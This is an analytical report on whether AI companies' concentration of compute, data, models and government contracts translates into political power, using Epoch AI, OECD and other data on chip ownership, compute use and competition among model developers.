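# Concentration of Computing Power, Data and Government Contracts in AI Companies as a Source of Political Power

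## What the claim says, and the terms it uses

A few companies own most of the computing power used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several of them also hold large amounts of personal data, or sell AI systems to governments and armies. Many researchers and campaigners argue that this position gives the companies, or a government that can direct them, political power that elections, courts and competitors cannot check.

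The claim draws a political conclusion from an economic premise, and evidence for the premise is not evidence for the conclusion. *Concentration* is the degree to which a few owners or sellers hold most of something, and anyone with good market data can measure it. But market data cannot show whether those owners can get what they want from a parliament, or exercise power over citizens without going through one.

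### The AI supply chain

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, divides the *AI supply chain* into five layers: chips, the data centres that house them, data, models and applications. A company is upstream of the companies it supplies and downstream of those it buys from.

Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors that AI needs, and AMD competes with it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Cloud companies put the chips into data centres and rent out the computing capacity, or *compute*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this business. These three companies, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle are the *hyperscalers*, the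 largest owners of data centres.

Developers also need data to train on. Much of it comes from the public web, and specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mercor supply or label more. Companies that run popular services hold some of the richest private data. World Commerce Review's *Big techs’ AI empire* lists Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp at Meta; Gmail, Maps and Search at Google; and LinkedIn and Microsoft 365 at Microsoft. Data appears in both the economic and political halves of the claim because a record of what people write and where they go is useful for watching them as well as for training models.

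The models come from *frontier developers*, companies that train AI at or near the highest level of ability reached at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Other developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The last layer consists of products built on models, such as chatbots, coding tools, office software and the data-analysis systems that Palantir sells to government agencies.

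Frost and colleagues found that, among the 20 largest AI firms, Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, along with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China, work in most or all of the five layers, counting what they build for their own use. The large listed American companies averaged two layers each in the early 2000s and now average three to four. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix have stayed specialised. OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but sell little computing power to others, and they are adding computing capacity through partnerships and investment deals. So a developer may rent its data centres from a company that sells a rival model. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers can have many models to choose from that all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

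Governments are mostly buyers in the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract ties between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, then ranked the organisations by how far upstream they are as suppliers. TSMC ranked highest, while US federal agencies and the US military were near the bottom, close to Uber and Salesforce. The ranking counts reported ties regardless of how much money each involves, and the search began from 36 model companies, so it shows position in the chain but little about size.

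How few companies hold a layer depends heavily on the layer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the layers on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index that competition authorities use:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is each firm's share of the market. A single seller scores 10,000, four equal sellers score 2,500, and US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculates about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 1,410 for cloud services, against 4,174 for high-speed memory, 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, and 10,000 for ASML's machines. The model figure is the least reliable, because it is based on traffic through one service, OpenRouter, and leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot directly. Even so, the figures fit poorly with the usual version of the claim, because manufacturers in Taiwan and the Netherlands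 that most voters have never heard of control the most concentrated markets, while the companies that dominate the public argument work in less concentrated ones.

### Political power, and three ways a company can have it

*Political power* is the ability to make, block or enforce decisions that bind the public. A minister who signs a regulation has it, and so does a donor who can keep a bill from reaching a vote. Someone can have this power without using it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open dispute whether merely having it is enough for domination. The evidence is therefore hard to interpret, because a company that has never threatened a government may lack the means to do so or may never have needed to.

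A company's terms of service are a borderline case of political power because they bind only customers, who can usually leave. Marciniak argues that such terms come to resemble public rules, a situation he calls private governance. He says the danger is greatest when four conditions coincide, none of them the company's size: the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed.

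The most familiar way for a company to gain political power is to influence officials through lobbying, campaign money, jobs and expert advice. This kind of influence always depends on a person who could refuse. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) studies such influence on policy as generative AI spreads. Taeihagh and his colleagues call the largest firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because, as NUS's *Big tech doesn’t just build the tools, it shapes the rules* explains, these firms work on every part of the policy process at once, while most big players push on only some of it.

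A government's dependence on a company's products works differently, because the official may want to refuse the company but be unable to. The political scientists Marius Busemeyer and Kathleen Thelen, in *Institutional Sources of Business Power* (2020), trace how such dependence develops. A state hands a public function to private firms, the arrangement becomes harder to change over the years, and eventually the state needs the firms' continued commitment more than they need the state's. Their examples come from education in Germany, Sweden and the United States. Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, apply a similar idea to American technology companies. They describe a loop in which agencies outsource a task, come to depend on the supplier, and so give it leverage over the next round of outsourcing. They distinguish privatisation, in which tasks move to companies,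 from state capture, in which decisions do. A long list of contracts therefore shows only privatisation. Showing state capture takes further evidence, such as a decision that went the supplier's way because the agency had no alternative.

Finally, a company may directly control a capability that acts on people, in which case it needs no official's agreement. Examples are surveillance and *AI labour*, meaning work that AI systems do in place of people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains that large undertakings have always needed large numbers of people who thought the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project needed 130,000 at its peak. An organisation with a big enough AI workforce could carry out such work without needing people's consent.

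Governments can also hold this kind of power, and they have more experience with it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI reduces the cost and labour of watching a population, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats concentration in companies and in states as two patterns with similar results for the individual. The claim therefore covers any government that can direct the companies.

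### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A few companies hold the key inputs to AI: compute, data and the most capable models.
2. They can keep rivals out, so their position lasts.
3. The inputs give them means of acting on governments or citizens.
4. Rivals, courts, elections and the state's own force do not cancel those means.
5. The result is worse than the feasible alternatives.

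The argument requires all five premises to be true, so a person can find each one plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

In economic terms, premise 2 is a claim about *market power*, the ability to keep prices above cost, or terms worse than competition would allow, without losing customers. Companies can protect this position through *foreclosure*, denying rivals an input or a route to customers that they need to compete. They can also rely on *lock-in*, where changing supplier would take so much time or money that the buyer stays. A company can also stay ahead by having a better product, without shutting anyone out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a period in which growth itself keeps speeding up,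 so that whoever starts slightly ahead pulls further away even if everyone is on the same growth curve. A short lead might then be enough, in which case the argument would not need premise 2.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on the kind of power involved. An election can remove officials who listened to a lobbyist, but it cannot immediately replace a software system, and it might have no effect on a company that controlled an automated security force.

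Premise 5 gets the least attention. Someone has to hold power, and the realistic alternatives include state control of AI, more competing companies, and releasing powerful models freely to everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration must also explain how influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail. Hadshar's profile takes the danger very seriously, but its counterarguments include the possibility that concentrated control would reduce other risks from AI.

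### Why concentration is not the same as political power

Two invented firms show that either of premises 1 and 3 can hold without the other. Maple sells transcription software and has 70% of its market, while three rivals have 10% each. Its customers keep their files in a common format and could leave within a week. Cedar sells air-defence software and has 10% of its market, as does each of its nine competitors. But one army has built its air defence around Cedar's system, has no other supplier, and would need years to replace it.

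On the index, Maple's market scores 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200, nearly three times the level that US agencies call highly concentrated. Cedar's scores 10 × 10² = 1,000, which would not raise concern. Suppose each firm threatens to withdraw its product unless parliament drops a bill. Maple's customers would move to a rival and the bill would go ahead, but Cedar's threat would force ministers to weigh the bill against the defence of their airspace.

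An economist might reply that this defines Cedar's market too broadly. If the market is "air-defence software that this army can use", Cedar has all of it and the index rises to 10,000. Akimitsu argues that a concentration figure is informative only when the market's boundary falls where substitution becomes hard. That is right, but drawing the boundary there requires knowing who could switch and how fast, which is the question of dependence. A firm could also hold all of a market that no government needs and gain no political power from it.

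Price is also a poor guide to leverage. Akimitsu uses the standard result that when the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the final product rises by 1% times that input's share of the cost. Suppose Cedar's licence takes up a thousandth of the army's budget. Doubling the fee would add 0.1% to the budget, which the army would reluctantly pay. Cedar has leverage because it could stop supplying the army. Gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, is a real example. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

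This comparison simplifies both firms. Maple may earn enough to pay for lobbyists and campaigns, which would give it influence over officials. But that influence would come from money, and a firm with a smaller share of a larger market could have more money. Cedar may depend on the army's payments as much as the army depends on its software, and the state could respond to the threat by getting a court order or taking control of the system. Cedar's position satisfies premise 3 but doesn't settle whether premise 4 is true.

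### Who takes which side

People who debate the claim fall into four rough camps. Critics of corporate power argue that most of the five premises describe the present. They include Späth and Molinero Junior and the AI Now Institute, a research group whose *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* accuses large technology companies of locking in customers and bending law and politics to consolidate their position. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) names data, compute and models as chokepoints and is closest to this camp on the economic premises.

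Economists who see the market as contested doubt premise 2. Some of their best evidence comes from the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, which finds technological leadership in models "highly contested". The brief only partly supports their view, because it also predicts that the structural risks to competition will grow. Akimitsu agrees that the model layer is competitive but sees the danger in the upstream bottlenecks, many of which are beyond the reach of any American competition authority.

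Civil libertarians and others who fear the state more than the companies are suspicious of premise 4 because it counts the state's own force among the checks on companies. They think that force is what most needs to be restrained, and they worry about companies mainly as suppliers of tools to the police, the security services and the army.

AI-risk researchers such as Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, worry mostly about systems more capable than today's and what a small group could do once AI labour replaced human cooperation. It matters little to them whether this group is in a company or a government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an extreme case in which one country, one company or one person ends up with almost all global power.

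## Who owns and who uses AI computing power

Whether a few companies hold the world's computing power depends on what "hold" means. A company can own chips, rent them, or have the practical ability to move them to another task or switch them off. The owner, the renter and the company with practical control are often different, because the best-known AI developers own very little of the hardware they use.

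### Who owns the chips

The fullest public estimates of who owns AI computing power come from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Most of that was in TPUs, the processors Google designs itself. Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Everyone else, including specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave, had a little under a quarter.

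These figures use *H100-equivalents*, a unit that puts different chips on one scale. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and software, which can make one chip much more useful than another with the same rating.

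Companies rarely publish how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. It first divides chip sellers' revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them. For 2024, this gave Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch AI then checks the results against each company's capital spending, which led it to raise Meta's share to about 13% for 2025. At 11%, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI work. Google's and Amazon's own chips are assigned to those companies, and Huawei's to China. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges and reports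 the median result.

This method can establish that five companies own most of the compute, but a difference of a few percentage points means little. An earlier version of Epoch AI's estimate gave the same five companies about two-thirds of the compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, and the figures "over 60%" and "two-thirds" still circulate. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for early 2024 by about as much as its most recent figure, so the versions differ mainly because it revised the whole series.

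The rise since early 2024 may not continue. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud companies, a group that excludes Meta. In the quarter ending in January 2026, its top five customers accounted for only slightly more than half even with Meta included, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth.

### Who uses them

OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of it. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and AI for fields such as video, biology and robotics.

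In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed with separate figures for each developer. The last column below shows each figure divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference estimate of how much compute was running at the time.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of working compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
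| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. That share depends on how quickly data centres install their chips. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and the 16 million figure assumes that installation takes three months. If it takes six, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used 51% of them.

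OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into a number of chips and gets almost the same number from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote to investors. DeepMind's range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its compute. About half goes to the cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems.

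The developers' share of the world's AI computing power is growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 and Anthropic's grew more than fivefold, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It finds that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's.

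In an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about a third of the compute coming online that year and would take 40% to 50% in 2027. He expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028 because, he says, they can outbid everyone else. A megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

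The forecast is arithmetically plausible. If two companies have 20% of the world's compute and theirs grows a third faster than the total each year, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. But they would have to keep up that pace while their own demand raised the price of compute. Patel thinks they might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to take 70% of the world's supply, and he doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much. He also says that safety rules or voluntary delays could keep the two companies' best models off the market, which would leave them less revenue to spend on compute. There is strong evidence that their share is rising, but the forecast that it will reach a majority by 2028 is one analyst's extrapolation.

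### Ownership on the concentration index

Chip ownership scores lower on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of percentage shares, than the five companies' combined 71% share might suggest. Google's 25% contributes 25² = 625 points. If the other four companies split the remaining 46% equally, each has 11.5% and together they contribute 4 × 11.5² = 529, bringing the total for the five to 1,154. An unequal split would raise the total somewhat. Smaller owners would add little, since 29 of them with 1% each would contribute only 29 points.

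By contrast, a chip designer with 90% of its market adds 90² = 8,100 to the index on its own. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is between eight and nine for 1,154 and just over one for 8,100.

In 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission lowered the threshold in their merger guidelines from 2,500 to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post. The chip designer is far above both thresholds, and the five owners are well below them.

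The low score for ownership is weak evidence of competition, though, because the ownership figures don't measure shares of a market. The guidelines apply the index to products that buyers can choose between, and much of the hardware in the ownership figures is not for rent. Meta has no cloud division, and Google needs many of its chips for search and advertising. A developer that wants 50,000 chips next month can choose only among companies with spare capacity, and there might be several or none. The ownership figures also add up purchases over several years, whereas a market share normally describes sales in one period.

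Akimitsu's index of 1,410 for cloud services, given earlier, measures something closer to a real market. But it is based on cloud revenue, which Akimitsu calls a substitute for installed computing capacity, so a company's share of that revenue could differ greatly from its share of the AI chips for rent.

### Chokepoints in chip production

Nvidia's share of chip design depends on whether the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves count as competition. The often-quoted figure of 90% dates from 2023, and Akimitsu gives 86% for 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million from all makers. That is about 65% of the computing power, which contributes 4,225 points to the index, still more than twice the US threshold.

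Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Some of these chips now compete directly with Nvidia's, because Anthropic buys TPUs as well as renting them.

More competition between chip designers reduces concentration less at earlier steps in the supply chain, because competing designers need many of the same suppliers. Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, by Akimitsu's figures, and TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging. The largest of the three makers of high-speed memory has about 57% of that market. Three companies supply 74% of chip-design software, and five make 90% of the silicon wafers.

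These companies can slow the growth of compute for everyone, even without meaning to. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects ASML, still the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, to produce about 100 a year by 2030. One limit is the supply of mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, which until recently didn't think it needed to expand so much. Patel thinks the machines will become so scarce that anyone who could buy one for $400 million should hold it and resell it later for over $1 billion. More money could speed up production, but every company in the supply chain would have to invest, and he expects that to take years.

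When chips are scarce, the companies that earn the most from each one can outbid the rest, so a production bottleneck in the Netherlands or Taiwan can increase the share of computing power held by two developers in San Francisco. A shortage of electricity can have a similar effect, even without a dominant supplier. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu, which favours companies that already have a site with power.

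### The split between countries

American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI finds that China's share is just over 5%, which is smaller than that of any of the top American hyperscalers, and that it has fallen over time. That figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past US export controls. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Adding 100,000 H100s would raise the country's share by only about half a percentage point.

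American companies also build data centres abroad, so a chip and its owner can be in different countries. Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast that about 70% of new AI capacity, measured in watts, is in the United States and less than 10% is in China, compared with 45–50% and 30–35% in 2022. *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), from the investment firm GSFM, puts 93% of the world's AI compute in America. That is hard to reconcile with Patel's estimate, because total capacity has grown so quickly that most of it is new. Both estimates put America far ahead, which is consistent with the size of individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

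However, Chinese developers are not far behind despite their small share of compute. Patel says that most of the leading ones have at most 100–200 megawatts each, while he expects Anthropic to have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Chinese developers can still train strong models because even a leading training run uses only part of a developer's compute. The main stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Patel estimates that a leading developer uses about half of its compute for research experiments, 40% for serving customers, and only 10% for developing the final model. More compute therefore lets a developer run more experiments and serve more customers (and, if AI systems come to replace workers, run more of those systems), but a developer doesn't need a large amount of compute to get close to the frontier.

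China's position could also improve. Patel expects its chip production to rise sharply from 2028 and thinks it could add 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2029. With mostly domestic chips, however, that capacity might provide only as much computing power as about 20 gigawatts of American chips.

### The cost of staying in the group

The largest owners' capital spending is high and still rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' total at $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025 and in July 2026 raised its 2026 plan to $195–205 billion, GSFM reports. The hyperscalers' total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as the large minority of Amazon's that goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

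Few companies could match these sums from their own profits, and even the hyperscalers are reaching their limit. Patel says they now spend nearly all the cash they generate on capital projects and borrow more. Outside investors have therefore begun to pay for data centres directly. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and completed the first $35 billion of financing in June 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects the two developers to eventually run their own data centres, as hyperscalers do. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic alone signed deals worth that amount in that period.

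If this continues, ownership of computing power could become less concentrated while its use becomes more so. Pension funds, lenders and data-centre builders would own a larger share of the world's chips and the five hyperscalers a smaller one, while OpenAI and Anthropic would use more of them. Someone who tracked only the 71% figure would miss the growing concentration in use.

### When the tenant has more control than the owner

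SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Although SpaceX trains competing models, Anthropic decides what most of those chips do while the lease lasts. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the company that provides it. This is a sensible rule for counting chips, but here it credits them to SpaceX, which has less say over their use.

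The longer the lease, the more it favours the tenant. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, so it keeps the same chips for several years. Patel estimates that each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt as the last, so by the time a long lease ends, the owner may get back hardware that is much less efficient than newer chips.

The owner of computing power can also come to depend on a company that rents it. Amazon built a campus in Indiana with about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, under the kind of partnership that competition authorities have examined. If these chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, Anthropic was using about 58% of Amazon's deployed Trainium2 capacity. Amazon would struggle to find another customer of that size. Anthropic would also find it hard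 to leave, but it could move part of its work to Google, SpaceX or CoreWeave, from which it also rents.

The owner of computing power can also keep control of it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own cloud customers, using capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI can't move that capacity to research, and it no longer receives a share of the revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026.

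Even a tenant with a strong contract depends on whoever operates the building, because the operator can physically cut the power. The tenant could sue, but its users would have no service until a court acted or the tenant found other chips. An operator that cut off a customer paying $15 billion a year would lose that rent and probably frighten off other tenants. A small developer that rents a few hundred chips has much less protection, because the operator could easily replace it.

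## Whether AI models are heading for monopoly

A few companies own most AI chips, but a developer with enough money can rent them, so this concentration need not lead to a monopoly in models. Premise 2 is that the leading companies can keep rivals out. Whether they can depends partly on how they treat competitors and partly on whether the cost of building models and the advantages of being ahead leave room for more than one or two developers.

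Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost, but how much a company appears to have depends on which costs are counted. A developer that charges $2 for a service that costs $1 to run seems to have plenty of market power, but it may be making no profit if it also spent heavily on training the model. Large markups are common in industries such as medicines and films, where most of the spending comes before the first sale. Profits that last after all costs are counted are a better sign of market power.

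A market is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could, as with a town's water pipes. *Market tipping* happens when a firm's lead attracts more customers, which extends the lead, until the firm has nearly the whole market. Social networks tipped because people joined the one their friends were on, even though a second network would not have been very expensive to run.

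### Why one developer might win

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, set out how the model business could end up with one dominant developer. They start with costs. Training is a *fixed cost*, which stays the same however many customers the model has. Running the model is a *variable cost*, which rises with use. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of serving one unit and Q the number of units sold, then:

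average cost = F/Q + c

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving a million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, costs $1. A developer that sells a billion of these million-token units has an average cost of $2 per unit, $1 for training and $1 for serving. One that sells 100 million has to recover the same $1 billion from a tenth of the sales, so its average cost is $10 + $1 = $11. If the larger developer charged $5, it would make $3 per unit, while the smaller one would lose $6 per unit at that price. On these numbers the market is a natural monopoly, because one developer could supply all billion units for $2 billion, while ten developers splitting them equally would spend a total of $11 billion.

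Market growth can shrink the small developer's disadvantage. If the market expands to 10 billion units, ten equal developers have an average cost of $2 and a monopolist $1.10, so the gap falls from $9 to 90 cents. But if the cost of training also grows tenfold, the gap is $9 again. Korinek and Vipra therefore think the outcome depends on whether the cost of training or the size of the market grows faster. They note that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, but they don't predict which will grow faster.

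F is hard to estimate. Dylan Patel's figures for power use and cost, given earlier, imply that the main stage of training Anthropic's Mythos cost at most $500 million. Research experiments cost far more. If Anthropic divides its compute as Patel thinks leading developers do, with about 60% going to experiments and final models, around $6 billion of the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was fixed cost. A follower can skip many of those experiments by copying what worked, which may help explain how developers with much less compute stay close to the leaders.

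A general-purpose model also spreads its fixed cost over many uses, which economists call an economy of scope. The same model can check code, translate a contract and plan a holiday, so a developer that sells to every industry has an advantage over one that sells only to lawyers.

Conversations with users supply training data, so a popular model can improve faster. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is real but small, because user data is not the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can favour the developer that is behind. If the first million conversations improve a model much more than the hundredth million, the laggard gains more from each new user than the leader does. People who use ChatGPT also get little direct benefit when others join it, so the effect that pushed social networks towards a single dominant firm is mostly missing.

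Other kinds of data are harder for a newcomer to get. Google can train on YouTube and xAI on posts from X. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey which found that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Developers can partly replace such material with model-generated data, but generating it takes compute, which again favours the largest developers.

Skilled researchers want to work where there are enough chips for ambitious experiments and where other good researchers already are, so a new company has to pay them extra to move. But staff can take their knowledge to a competitor or start their own. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and xAI had a model in the top three of a popular ranking 17 months after the company was founded.

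The last of Korinek and Vipra's mechanisms could matter most. A developer whose AI helps write code and run experiments will build its next model faster. If nobody else has tools as good, that developer could keep pulling ahead until it dominates the market. This can happen only if the tools improve faster than further progress becomes harder.

A monopoly requires more than accelerating progress. When developers follow the same accelerating path, the gap in ability between them widens, but a developer that starts four months late still reaches each level four months after the first. To lengthen that delay, the leader needs an advantage the follower won't have on reaching the same point, such as more compute or a way to stop others from learning its methods.

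Forecasters disagree about how soon this could happen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI will probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

### Falling prices and changing leaders

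Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a large lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra had revised their account to describe competition as fierce.

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of text models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Entry on this scale suggests that the market is not closing to new companies, although the count gives a start-up with a handful of customers the same weight as Google.

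A more demanding measure is the OECD's AI Economic Frontier, the set of cheapest models available at each level of quality. Two developers had a model on the frontier three years ago and eight do now, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. The OECD also estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. It still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

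*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines what customers use, mainly with data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its traffic, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) each led at some point in the year. The price of matching GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. This is a much larger fall than in the OECD's index because it tracks the lowest price for a level of ability that was no longer impressive.

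The lead was also closely contested in late 2026. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

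The lead changes hands among the same companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already three of the top four developers in Korinek and Vipra's ranking from November 2024. Demirer and colleagues found 75 developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter by December 2025 but only 10 developers of closed models, a number unchanged since April. A market with three leaders isn't a monopoly, and competition among them can give customers good prices. It may do less to limit their political power, since all three could want the same thing from a government.

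### What the usage data can show

OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Microsoft's Azure alone processed about as many tokens in the second quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in nearly the whole year. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) points out that the service does not capture direct chatbot use or popular coding tools such as Cursor, which send their requests elsewhere. Programming makes up nearly half of OpenRouter's traffic, and role-play about another 15%.

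OpenRouter's customers also pay a fee for a service whose main attraction is that it makes changing models easy, so one would expect them to switch more often than hospitals or banks do. The data are good evidence that a better model can win customers quickly when switching is easy, but they don't show how many of the world's customers can switch that easily.

Even on OpenRouter, competition looks weaker within each kind of work. Demirer and colleagues calculated a separate Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for each use and found values between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation, all well above the US threshold of 1,800. The index for all uses together was much lower because different companies lead in different kinds of work. These uses aren't necessarily separate markets, since a developer that is strong in marketing could also compete for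 translators. But a law firm choosing a model may have fewer good options than the overall index suggests.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of Azure business customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. However, most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, and the researchers think they were mainly experimenting with the others. These shares probably overstate how many firms had a second supplier, because a firm that used two versions of GPT counted as using two models, and nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's.

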